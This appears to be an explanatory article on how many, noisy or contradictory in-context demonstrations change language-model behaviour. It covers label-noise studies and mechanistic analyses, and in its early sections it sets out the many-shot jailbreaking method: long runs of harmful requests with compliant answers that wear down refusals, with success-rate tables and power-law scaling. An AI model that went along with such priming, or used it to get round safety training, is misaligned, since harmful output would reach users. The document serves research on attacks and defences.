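# How mixed, noisy and contradictory examples in a long prompt change a language model's behaviour

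## What are demonstrations, and how do many of them change a model's behaviour?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a prompt, computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, and repeats. The prompt has to fit inside the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. Anthropic's research summary *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) put context windows at about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, the length of a long essay. By April 2024, some models could take in a million tokens or more, the length of several long novels.

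People fill part of that room with examples. A restaurant owner who wants to sort customer comments into good and bad could write instructions, or could paste in a few comments with their answers, such as "the soup was cold" (negative) and "our waiter was lovely" (positive), followed by a new comment with no answer, "they lost our booking". Most models will reply "negative", in one lower-case word, although nobody told them to use one word or which words to choose from. Each pair of comment and answer is called a demonstration, or shot, and the change in behaviour that the pairs cause is called in-context learning. The model's weights, the numbers that training sets, don't change, so the effect doesn't carry over to a new conversation without the examples.

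Developers train a model in two stages before it reads any prompt. The model first learns from a huge body of text. Developers then train it further to help with ordinary requests and decline dangerous ones. This second stage includes safety training, and a reply that declines a request is called a refusal. A safety-trained model will sort the restaurant's comments, but it will probably refuse to write a threatening letter to a customer who left one.

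The two kinds of learning can conflict, because the examples in a prompt may show an assistant doing what safety training discouraged. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) studied this conflict using prompts with hundreds of demonstrations of undesirable behaviour. In a many-shot attack, the prompt contains dozens to hundreds of harmful requests with compliant answers, followed by a new harmful request.

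The result is a form of behaviour drift, a shift in how a model acts as its context fills, compared with how it acts on the same request alone. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical case, in which a model refuses a harmful request in isolation but answers it after a long run of harmful examples. Drift can also happen without an attacker. Anil and colleagues point to the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in long conversations, and expect similar drift in agents, models that pursue a goal over many steps. *Drift No More?* (2025) distinguishes context drift, where a model loses or garbles information from earlier in a conversation, from alignment drift, where it departs from the behaviour its developers intended. Experiments with harmful demonstrations concern alignment drift.

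### Three ways to measure the change

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. A related measure is the compliance rate, the share that the model does not refuse. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) measure the compliance rate, using an automated classifier to identify refusals.

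The compliance rate and the attack success rate measure different things. A model can begin with "sure" and then produce something vague, hedged or useless. That reply raises the compliance rate but should not raise the attack success rate, though whether it does depends on the judge. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, warns that a single automated judge tends to reward compliant openings even when the substance is harmless. Franco attacked three recent Anthropic models and gave 6,840 apparent successes to five judge models from five companies. GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% of them harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash rated only 20.0% harmful. Comparing success rates across papers that used different judges is therefore risky, and trends within one paper are much safer to interpret.

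The third measure, negative log-likelihood, needs no judge. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular answer, so a lower value means a more likely answer. Its main advantage is that it can detect changes that sampling would miss. If extra demonstrations raise the probability of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in a thousand, a researcher who samples a hundred replies before and after will most likely see no harmful ones and report a success rate of zero both times. The negative log-likelihood, in natural logarithms, would fall from 13.8 to 6.9.

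This measure tracks one fixed wording, so it would miss an equally harmful answer given in other words. It can also fall just because the demonstrations make the length and style of the target answer more probable, even if the model still refuses nearly every time.

### More demonstrations, more harmful answers

Anil and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. For the main test, they used harmful questions in four categories based on AI companies' usage policies. A prompted copy of Claude 2.0 classified each reply as a refusal or a potentially harmful answer, and its labels matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 examples. The rates of harmful answers were as follows.

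| Demonstrations | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Up to eight demonstrations have essentially no effect, and the small fluctuations in that range come from a few answers. The attack's success rates began to rise sharply somewhere between 16 and 32 demonstrations, and were still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. Anyone who tested Claude 2.0 with only five examples would have concluded that it was safe against this attack.

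The number of demonstrations needed depends heavily on the behaviour. In another test, which paired innocent questions with insulting answers, more than half of Claude 2.0's replies were insulting after about eight demonstrations. On yes-or-no questions about malign traits such as psychopathy, all five models in the study (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B) gave the undesirable answer almost every time by around 128 demonstrations. Changing a yes to a no is a much smaller change than writing a harmful plan, so these near-100% rates are not a general failure rate.

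A separate group within the same team repeated the attack with its own code on HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. With 128 demonstrations, the attack succeeded on 31% of requests to Claude 2.0. The best earlier automated attack in the comparison succeeded on 2%.

### The power law

The flat top of the table hides a steady change underneath. When Anil and colleagues plotted the negative log-likelihood of the harmful answers instead of their frequency, it fell smoothly and predictably as demonstrations accumulated. They fitted it with a power law:

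expected negative log-likelihood = C n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of demonstrations, and the average is over many harmful requests. C sets the height of the curve at the start, the exponent α sets how fast it falls, and K is the floor it approaches. If K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives log(NLL) = log C − α log n, which is a straight line on log-log axes with intercept log C and slope −α.

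The intercept reflects how unlikely the harmful answer is before the examples have had much effect, and the exponent reflects the speed of in-context learning. Strictly, the intercept is the value at one demonstration, since the formula goes to infinity at zero. The paper also tries a variant, C(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, where n_c is another fitted constant. This variant stays finite at zero demonstrations and fits small n better.

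An example with invented numbers shows why the difference matters. Suppose there is a single request and K is zero, and we convert each negative log-likelihood back into a probability.

| Demonstrations | C = 8, α = 0.5 | C = 16, α = 0.5 | C = 8, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 (0.03%) | 16.0 (0.00001%) | 8.0 (0.03%) |
| 16 | 2.0 (14%) | 4.0 (1.8%) | 4.0 (1.8%) |
| 64 | 1.0 (37%) | 2.0 (14%) | 2.8 (6%) |
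| 256 | 0.5 (61%) | 1.0 (37%) | 2.0 (14%) |
| 4,096 | 0.13 (88%) | 0.25 (78%) | 1.0 (37%) |

Doubling C makes the model look much safer at one demonstration, but the attacker can get back to a 37% chance by using 256 examples instead of 64. Halving the exponent has no effect at one demonstration, but it raises the number of examples needed for a 37% chance from 64 to 4,096. With an exponent of zero, more examples would never help the attacker. A floor would also protect the model, because with K = 2 the probability could never rise above 14%, however long the prompt. These differences matter because safety training, in experiments by Anil and colleagues, mostly raised the intercept and left the exponent alone.

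The real curves average logarithms over many requests, and the average of logarithms is not the logarithm of the average, so they don't convert into success rates as neatly as in this table. But the general shape seems reliable, since *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) replicated the power law on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta.

The effect of model size is less clear. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents and needed fewer demonstrations. But in an appendix, Anil and colleagues fit results from an older family of models on two ordinary question sets using the same exponent for every model size.

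Power laws also appear on harmless tasks. The same team tested the base model behind Claude 2.0, the version before safety training, on six ordinary question sets covering subjects such as logic, trivia and common sense. The negative log-likelihood of the desired answers again followed power laws. This is only modest evidence that a many-shot attack is just in-context learning with harmful examples, because quite different processes can produce a power law. If so, it would be hard to block the attack without damaging a useful ability.

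The paper offers a toy model of one such process. The model condenses each demonstration into a summary, and a single attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) averages the summaries. As demonstrations accumulate, the average approaches a fixed value. The expected probability of a harmful answer also approaches a limit, and its distance from that limit shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Anil and colleagues left it to later work to check whether real models do this. If they did, the limit would depend on the average over everything in the prompt, so the effect of harmless demonstrations would depend on their share of the total.

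### Examples from other topics

The attack would be of limited use if it needed demonstrations that closely matched the final request, because the attacker would already need answers of the kind they wanted. Anil and colleagues therefore tested it with demonstrations on different topics from the final requests, which concerned deception. The attack failed when every demonstration came from the discrimination category. When the demonstrations came from all the categories except deception, it worked about as well as with matching examples.

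That full recovery was the best case. For most of the other categories, diverse off-topic demonstrations worked less well than matching ones, although the rate of harmful answers still rose as more were added. In the HarmBench replication, examples from the same category as the request also gave a boost, mostly when there were few of them.

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) offers one explanation, treating each harmful demonstration as evidence for a harmful mode of behaviour. Two demonstrations on the same theme largely repeat each other, so the second adds little evidence, while demonstrations on different themes overlap less and provide more evidence together. A simpler explanation fits the result just as well. A hundred answers about discrimination are consistent with the narrow rule "answer questions about discrimination", while a mixed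 set leaves "answer anything" as the obvious pattern.

All of this describes models from 2023. Some later models resist much better. With 256 harmful demonstrations and no added defence, Chen and colleagues measured attack success rates of only 10.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3. Dai and Patel found it hard to change the behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B at all. Other later models are still vulnerable, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the success rate peaked at 63.5% in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

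### How examples can disagree

In the standard many-shot attack, all the demonstrations show the same behaviour. Long contexts in ordinary use are less consistent, and a prompt can contradict itself in several ways.

Some of the answers may be wrong. If the restaurant owner mislabels a few comments by accident, the prompt contains label noise. If the owner swaps "positive" and "negative" throughout, the labels are flipped, so the examples are consistent with one another but contradict the ordinary meaning of the words. According to Dai and Patel's summary, earlier studies disagree about how much correct labels matter.

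A prompt may also mix harmful and harmless demonstrations. In a harmful compliance demonstration the assistant answers a harmful request, and in a benign compliance demonstration it answers a harmless one. The harmful fraction is the share of demonstrations that are harmful. Benign demonstrations might strengthen a general tendency to comply, since the assistant complies in both kinds, or they might lead the model to act more like a well-behaved assistant. Researchers can test this by holding the number of harmful demonstrations fixed, adding benign ones, and measuring whether harmful compliance falls (dilution) or rises (amplification).

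Refusal demonstrations, in which the assistant declines a harmful request, directly contradict harmful demonstrations because they give the opposite answer to the same sort of request. A single example can also contain a contradiction, when it shows a bad answer in full next to a label, correction or rebuke that marks the answer as bad.

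## What happens when some of the example answers are wrong?

Examples that disagree are easiest to study in ordinary classification, because every item has a known right answer and safety training plays no part. Suppose the restaurant owner gives the model six labelled comments and asks it to label a seventh. The owner's prompt could take any of three forms.

| Comment | Correct labels | Label noise | Flipped labels |
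|---|---|---|---|
| The soup was cold | negative | negative | positive |
| Our waiter was lovely | positive | negative | negative |
| Best pizza in town | positive | positive | negative |
| We waited an hour | negative | positive | positive |
| The dessert was perfect | positive | positive | negative |
| The music was far too loud | negative | negative | positive |
| **They lost our booking** (desired answer) | negative | negative | positive |

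In the noisy prompt, the owner still wants the true answer, so the model should ignore the two mistakes and reply "negative". In the flipped prompt, that same reply would be a failure, because a model that learns from the examples should reply "positive". Flipped labels are closer than label noise to a many-shot attack, where consistent examples contradict what the model learned in training.

With two possible labels, noise turns into flipping as the share of wrong labels grows. If a coin toss decides each label, about half are wrong, and the labels contain no information about which comments are good. Once more than half are wrong, the opposite rule fits the examples better than the true one.

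### Random labels and the start of the dispute

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, reported that correct labels hardly mattered. They tested six language models, the largest of which was GPT-3 with about 175 billion parameters, on 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. Most prompts held 16 demonstrations. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Even prompts with only wrong answers often produced better scores than prompts with no demonstrations. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of the benefit of correct demonstrations when all the answers were wrong.

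Other parts of the demonstrations mattered more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example texts with unrelated sentences, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the label words with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points for models that predicted the label directly. They concluded that demonstrations mainly convey the kind of input text, the possible answers and the format. On this account, the owner's six comments lead the model to answer "positive" or "negative", and its training determines which.

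But the paper notes that several of the models that predicted labels directly did no better than random guessing on many of the classification datasets. Wrong labels can't make a model much less accurate if it is already guessing. Half of the set-ups also used an indirect approach called the channel method, which computes how probable the comment is given each label, instead of how probable each label is given the comment.

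*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) repeated the experiment with direct prediction on 17 classification datasets, and found a much larger effect. The study varied the share of correct labels and fitted a straight line to the resulting accuracy:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (share of correct labels)

The slope β₁ measures how much wrong labels reduce accuracy. Its average was 0.309, so accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each additional percentage point of wrong labels. Random labels in a two-way task are about half wrong, which would imply a loss of roughly 15 points, three times the top of the range that Min and colleagues reported.

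The effect of wrong labels varied greatly between tasks. Slopes ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815 on a hate speech dataset, where going from all correct to all wrong labels lowered GPT-J's score by about 80 points. Slopes below 0.1 mostly came from tasks that the models could barely do. The channel method and a detailed task description in the prompt each reduced the effect of wrong labels, while using more demonstrations, up to 16, increased it. Larger models were generally more sensitive, though this levelled off at around 6 billion parameters.

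The paper also defines a ground-truth label effect ratio, which measures how much of the benefit of demonstrations depends on correct labels:

ratio = (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with no demonstrations)

If a model scores 60% without demonstrations, 70% with random labels and 80% with correct ones, the ratio is 0.5. Half of the 20-point gain depends on correct labels, and the other half remains with random ones. The ratio is more useful than asking whether labels matter, since both studies found that correct labels account for some of the benefit but not all of it.

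Part of the hate speech result may have a different cause. If most comments in a dataset are harmless, swapping the labels makes most answers in the prompt "hateful", and the model may just copy the more common label. The study tested this by balancing the labels in the demonstrations for datasets with uneven classes. The average slope fell, but it was still 0.189 for GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter open model, and 0.308 for GPT-J.

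### Do models follow flipped labels?

A model could be insensitive to random labels because it ignores all labels, or because it stops using labels that follow no consistent rule. Flipped labels can distinguish these explanations because they follow a consistent rule.

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped between 0% and 100% of the example labels on six two-way tasks, with 16 examples per class. They scored every reply against the true answer, so low accuracy means that a model followed the flipped labels. Small models barely changed their answers, but OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with all of them flipped. It would have scored 9.7% if it had reversed every answer, so it mostly followed the flipped labels.

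Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override the usual meaning of labels appears in large models. This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the accuracy of the original GPT-3 models never fell clearly below guessing, and they classify even the 175-billion-parameter version as "small" for that reason. Google's PaLM models provide better evidence, because they share their training data and differ only in size. The largest effect in that family was a drop in accuracy to 31%.

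Instruction tuning, which trains a model on tasks phrased as instructions, made PaLM worse at following flipped labels. Even when every label was flipped, the tuned versions' accuracy did not fall below chance. But text-davinci-002, from OpenAI's InstructGPT family, also had this kind of training, and it followed flipped labels more than any other model whose figure the paper singles out, so instruction tuning in general can't be what prevents a model from following them.

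*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) examined probabilities as well as answers. A language model assigns a probability to every token in its prompt, given the tokens before it, so the probability of the tenth label shows what the model would predict after nine demonstrations. The paper used this to measure predictions at every prompt length up to the limit of the context window, for Falcon, LLaMa and LLaMa-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

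Random labels nearly always made predictions worse when the model could otherwise do the task. On movie reviews, they lowered LLaMa-2-70B's average log-likelihood by 0.51, which means the typical probability it gave the right answer fell by about 40%. Changes in accuracy were often harder to see, because a model can give the right answer a lower probability and still choose it.

Kossen and colleagues give four reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little effect:

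- They measured only the final answers, and not the probabilities.
- They used 16 demonstrations, while the effect of random labels grows in longer prompts.
- Most of their models were small, and larger models react more.
- Performance on some tasks may have been close to guessing.

These reasons are convincing, although the second is only partly fair. Min and colleagues did vary the number of demonstrations in a smaller test, and the loss from random labels was mostly between 0.8 and 1.6 points whatever the number. That test used models below 13 billion parameters, so it can't rule out a loss that grows with more demonstrations in larger models.

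Kossen and colleagues showed that models can learn a new rule from labels by asking them which of two of the paper's authors had written each of the pair's private messages to each other. No model could have learned the answers in training, yet nearly all of them did better than guessing, so they must have learned something from the labels in the prompt.

Models learned flipped labels less well. They still predicted them better than chance, even the small models that should have ignored them according to Wei and colleagues. But they were much less certain than with normal labels, and beyond a certain point more examples didn't narrow the gap. With the arbitrary labels A and B, models learned either assignment about equally easily, faster than flipped labels but slower than normal ones. So the meanings of "positive" and "negative" add to the difficulty of learning a new rule. An instruction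 explaining the flip helped only when the prompt contained few demonstrations.

The two papers disagree partly because they set different standards for overriding a preference. Wei and colleagues asked whether the most likely answer changed, while Kossen and colleagues also asked whether the model became as certain of the new answer as it had been of the old one. A large model can change its answer without becoming as certain of the new one. The claim that no number of demonstrations would close this gap is an extrapolation, because the models' context windows limited how many could be tested.

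Agarwal and colleagues tested flipped labels with far more examples in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024). Later papers cite this work for seemingly opposite conclusions. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, credits it with showing that many demonstrations can overcome biases, while Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, cites it as evidence that smaller models struggle even with hundreds of demonstrations. These descriptions could both be right if the outcome depends on model size. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), which reused the flipped financial-sentiment task, found that getting a model to follow flipped labels took substantially more demonstrations than getting it to adopt a persona.

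### Newer models

Krishna Kumar tested eight open models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on prompts containing one to eight examples. With eight correct examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 92.5% of movie reviews correctly. With eight examples whose labels were flipped, it got 47.4% right and followed the flipped rule on the other 52.6%, about the same as random guessing.

The results in Krishna Kumar don't quite support the paper's conclusion that a few demonstrations can't change what labels mean to models of this size. On sentiment tasks, one flipped demonstration lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40. Accuracy was still falling when the experiment stopped, so the model may have been partway through switching to the flipped labels. On a news dataset with more than two topics, though, 43.9% of answers were correct and only 20.8% followed the flipped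 rule. About a third matched neither, so contradictory labels can also just make a model less accurate.

The effect of wrong answers might depend on how a model processes its prompt. A transformer, the design behind most language models, can access every earlier token directly, while a state-space model carries forward a compressed summary of them. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, compared three transformers, two state-space models and two hybrids, all with roughly a billion parameters. On tasks that required reading a passage, the share of correct labels strongly affected all seven models, contrary to what Min and colleagues had found on datasets from the same collection.

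All seven models also improved at predicting flipped labels when they received flipped demonstrations. This test is easier than it sounds, because Wang and colleagues report the gain over a matching condition with no demonstrations, where a model that gives the true answers would score badly against flipped ones. A gain shows that the model moved towards the new rule, but not that it mastered it. The results still suggest that very small models respond to flipped labels, as Kossen and colleagues argued.

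If the prompt alone isn't enough, developers can also change the model's weights. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, tested Gemma-2 27B, an open Google model, on a puzzle about whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. In one version, "yes" meant no and "no" meant yes. Examples in the prompt worked poorly on their own. Fine-tuning, which updates the weights using examples of the task, worked much better, and fine-tuning on prompts that themselves contained examples worked best. Telling the model explicitly that the answers were flipped gave a further large improvement. The model clearly could represent the reversed rule, but the examples in the prompt weren't enough to make it use that rule.

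Liu found a case where demonstrations easily override meaning. Six base models (models without instruction tuning) with up to 8 billion parameters had to decide whether short descriptions referred to a dog or a cat. When all eight demonstrations were labelled "cat", the models got at most 12% of the dog descriptions right, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. The comparison is most convincing for Qwen3-8B, because only its score of 86% was far above chance. That model still got 42% right when seven of the eight labels were "cat", but none when all eight were.

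Liu argues that the models treat the labels in the prompt as a complete list of allowed answers, rather than inferring the rule "always answer cat", even though that rule fits the prompt perfectly. When the labels were nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex", models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". This would also explain why random labels can be fairly harmless, since the right answer is usually still among them.

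The labels in the demonstrations limit a model's answers less strictly than Liu suggests. In a version with four animals, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-8B still answered "dog" correctly on almost half of the dog descriptions when the demonstrations used only "cat", "bird" and "fish". Random labels also reduced accuracy here far more than Min and colleagues' results suggest, from 92% to 45% for Qwen3-8B.

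Most of Liu's tests used plain text prompts. In that format, two instruction-tuned models showed the same collapse, with gaps of 52 to 87 points. Putting the demonstrations into the normal chat format reduced the gap to 18 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and reversed it for a Qwen model, so the size of the effect in an ordinary chatbot is hard to predict.

### Noise rate and number of demonstrations

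It is easier to see why a model might tolerate noise in a much simpler system. Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026), in *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, trained one on artificial two-way tasks. Each example is a list of numbers x with a label y of +1 or −1. The two classes are clouds of points centred on μ and −μ, where μ changes from task to task. The system first computes

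m = (1/N) × (y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + y_N x_N)

where N is the number of demonstrations. This average is an estimate of μ. The system then classifies a new point by the sign of m·Wx, where W is a table of weights that it learned in training.

If each label has a chance ε of being wrong, the expected value of m is (1 − 2ε)μ. With 20% noise, this is 60% as long as μ but points in the same direction, so the answers stay the same. With 40% noise it shrinks to 20%, and with 50% it is zero. Above 50% it points the opposite way, and the system gives flipped answers. It flips readily because it starts with no information about what the labels mean. A language model has already learned their meanings from a huge body of text, and the demonstrations have to compete with those meanings.

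Chance also matters in a short prompt. With 20 demonstrations and 20% noise, Chandrupatla and colleagues report 100% accuracy on new points with correct labels. They report good results at 40% noise too, although training accuracy never reached 100%. This is to be expected, because wrong labels outnumber right ones in about 13% of prompts of that length. The chance of a wrong majority depends on the noise rate and the number of demonstrations.

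| Chance that each label is wrong | 5 demonstrations | 15 demonstrations | 101 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 0.4% | under 0.001% |
| 40% | 32% | 21% | 2% |
| 60% | 68% | 79% | 98% |

Wang and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations from 4 to 32 and found roughly the pattern that a majority vote among them would produce. When 75% of the labels were correct, five of their seven models improved as the prompt grew. When 25% or none were correct, more demonstrations made the models worse. Most of the change happened within the first eight demonstrations.

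Other studies also found that classification can tolerate a fair amount of noise. In *From Compression to Expression* (2025), performance was largely unaffected when up to 40% of the example pairs were incorrect. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026) trained transformers on artificial classification tasks with 30% wrong labels. The transformers were about as accurate as standard methods and used essentially the same internal procedure as without noise.

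These figures don't give a noise rate that is safe for every task, because the effect of wrong labels varies between datasets. If the linear fit in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* held exactly, 20% wrong labels would lower the score by about 6 points on average, but by about 16 on the hate speech dataset. Correct labels don't guarantee a good prompt either. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) altered the example questions while keeping every answer right, and accuracy still sometimes fell substantially, especially with smaller models and on harder tasks.

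Wrong examples do more harm when the answer is a number than when it is a category. In *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025), models had to work out a mathematical function from 39 examples. Random errors in 10 of the outputs clearly worsened their predictions, wherever those examples appeared in the prompt. An error in a number can shift the whole fitted curve, while a classifier only has to put a comment on the right side of a boundary. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) found that even one wrong example can mislead a model that has to infer a hidden rule.

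## Why can one contradictory example outweigh several correct ones?

A single wrong answer among several right ones often does significant harm to a language model's performance, even though the right ones outnumber it. Jiao, Wang and Hu tested this effect in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, and then examined the models' internal computations to find out why it happens.

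### Two tasks that depend on the examples

A model can classify restaurant comments correctly from its training alone, without using the examples in the prompt. This makes it hard to tell how the model handles examples that contradict each other. Jiao and colleagues therefore chose two tasks that models can barely do without examples.

In the first task, operator induction, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and the model has to work out which from solved problems. The task comes from *VL-ICL Bench* (2024), which presents the problems as images. The table works through one of Jiao and colleagues' text prompts, which has four demonstrations, the third of them corrupted. Bold numbers match the answer given in the prompt.

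| Prompt | If ? means plus | If ? means minus | If ? means times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 ? 6 = 14 | **14** | 2 | 48 |
| 3 ? 5 = 8 | **8** | −2 | 15 |
| 7 ? 2 = 5 | 9 | **5** | 14 |
| 9 ? 4 = 13 | **13** | 5 | 36 |
| 6 ? 3 = (question) | 9 | 3 | 18 |

Addition fits three of the four demonstrations, subtraction fits one and multiplication fits none. A model that followed the majority would add and answer 9, while one that followed the corrupted demonstration would answer 3.

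Three demonstrations of addition and one of subtraction favour addition by much more than three to one. Suppose each demonstration has a 20% chance of being wrong, and wrong ones are equally likely to use either of the other two operators. The probability of seeing these four demonstrations is proportional to 0.8³ × 0.1 = 0.0512 if the true operator is addition, and to 0.1³ × 0.8 = 0.0008 if it is subtraction. If both operators were equally likely beforehand, addition is now 64 times as likely. With seven correct demonstrations and one corrupted one, addition would be about 262,000 times as likely.

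The second task uses invented words. Each demonstration translates a two-word phrase into a colour and an object, and the invented colour word stays the same throughout the prompt. In one prompt, "zandolex" means purple when it describes a sheep, a scarf and a flower, but blue when it describes a hat. The model then has to name the colour of another zandolex object, and the majority answer is purple.

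The study tested four models, Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, where the last number is the size in billions of parameters. Without demonstrations, they got 3% to 8% of the word questions right and 32% to 42% of the operator questions, where guessing would give about 33%. Four correct demonstrations raised these scores to between 82% and 99%.

Jiao and colleagues asked each question with a clean set of demonstrations, then replaced the answer in one demonstration and asked the question again. They repeated this for every demonstration position in the prompt. With four demonstrations, this gave 720 comparisons per model on the operator task and 1,200 on the word task.

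### The damage from one example

Corrupting one demonstration lowered accuracy by up to 58 percentage points on the operator task, and by 16 points on average across all cases tested. Accuracy still fell when there were eight demonstrations, seven of them correct.

Most of the resulting errors matched the corrupted example. Among operator questions that a model got right with clean demonstrations but wrong with a corrupted one, the wrong answer was the corrupted operator 81% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B. Choosing at random between the two wrong operators would give 50%. The Llama result is harder to interpret because that model was unreliable even on clean prompts, with 83% accuracy after four clean demonstrations but only 69% after six.

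Too little reasoning is an unlikely explanation, since Jiao and colleagues prompted the models to think step by step and switched on the Qwen models' extended reasoning. But they didn't mention in the prompt that a demonstration could be wrong, and a model that detected the contradiction had no instructions for handling it.

The damage also depended on where the corrupted demonstration appeared. Every demonstration carries the same amount of evidence, so a model that weighted them equally would lose the same accuracy wherever the error appeared. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* also reports a strong bias towards recent examples in experiments that mixed harmful and harmless demonstrations.

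### Where the two rules appear inside the model

A transformer passes text through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to this list. After the last layer, a final step converts the list into probabilities for the next token. Jiao and colleagues used two methods to read the list at earlier layers.

A linear probe is a small classifier that computes a weighted sum of the list of numbers at one layer and converts the result into a probability. For each operator, Jiao and colleagues trained probes on 600 prompts, half of which contained at least one demonstration of that operator. When they corrupted one demonstration, the probes detected both the correct operator and the corrupted one. Both signals were clearest in the early and middle layers, roughly 5 to 20.

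The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's final step to a layer's intermediate activations, which gives the probabilities the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. Both operators had probabilities close to zero in early layers, and the probabilities rose sharply in late layers. At the latest layer in the paper's main example, the correct operator had a probability of 0.53 with clean demonstrations, and the alternative had almost none. With one corrupted demonstration, the correct operator had a probability of 0.39 and the alternative 0.22. The correct operator was therefore less than twice as probable as the alternative, even though correct demonstrations outnumbered corrupted ones three to one.

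Jiao and colleagues conclude that a model's early and middle layers encode both conflicting rules, and its late layers select one.

The evidence for the first phase is fairly weak. The probes learned to detect an operator even when it appeared in only one demonstration, but almost any model that processes the whole prompt will carry that information somewhere, so a successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses it. The logit lens has the opposite weakness. It could miss a rule the model had already selected, because it only detects a choice in a form that the final step can convert into a word.

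Both methods also used a modified prompt that asked for the operator's name immediately. But in the accuracy tests, the models could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning and answer. The two-phase account therefore applies to direct answers, and errors during written reasoning may develop differently.

### The attention heads involved

Jiao and colleagues next looked for the attention heads responsible for each phase. They gave the name vulnerability heads to those that attend heavily to a particular demonstration and whose output changes a lot when that demonstration is corrupted. The score multiplies the two properties:

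vulnerability = attention to the demonstration × (size of the change in output / size of the clean output)

Attention to a demonstration is measured from the last token before the answer and averaged over the demonstration's tokens. The two properties were only weakly correlated, so heavy attention alone is not enough for a high score. The highest-scoring heads were mostly in early and middle layers.

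Susceptible heads affect the final choice more directly. A head's preference is how much more it adds to the score of the correct operator than to the score of the corrupted one. Its susceptibility is how much this preference falls when one demonstration is corrupted. For example, if "plus" is correct and a head adds 2.0 to the score for "plus" and 0.5 to the score for "minus" on a clean prompt, its preference is 1.5. If it adds 1.0 and 1.2 after the corruption, its preference is −0.2 and its susceptibility is 1.7. Heads with high susceptibility were mostly in late layers.

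A high score doesn't prove that a head causes errors, so Jiao and colleagues removed the contribution of the 5, 8 or 10 highest-scoring heads of each kind by masking them, then measured accuracy on corrupted operator prompts. The table gives the range of relative changes in accuracy across the three settings.

| Model | Vulnerability heads | Susceptible heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +1.6% to +8.5% | +8.2% to +10.3% | −4.7% to −0.9% |
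| Qwen3-4B | +0.9% to +1.9% | +1.6% to +1.9% | −4.2% to −0.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0% to +11.1% | +0.9% to +4.3% | −4.4% to −0.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.0% to +4.6% | +1.3% to +2.0% | −4.9% to −0.9% |

Masking random heads always made the models worse, so the improvements are probably real, but they are small. The percentages are relative, so a 10% improvement would raise accuracy from 50% to 55%, and only two of the four models reached 10% in any condition. Jiao and colleagues report these changes only for corrupted prompts, so it isn't clear whether the same masking would damage performance on clean ones.

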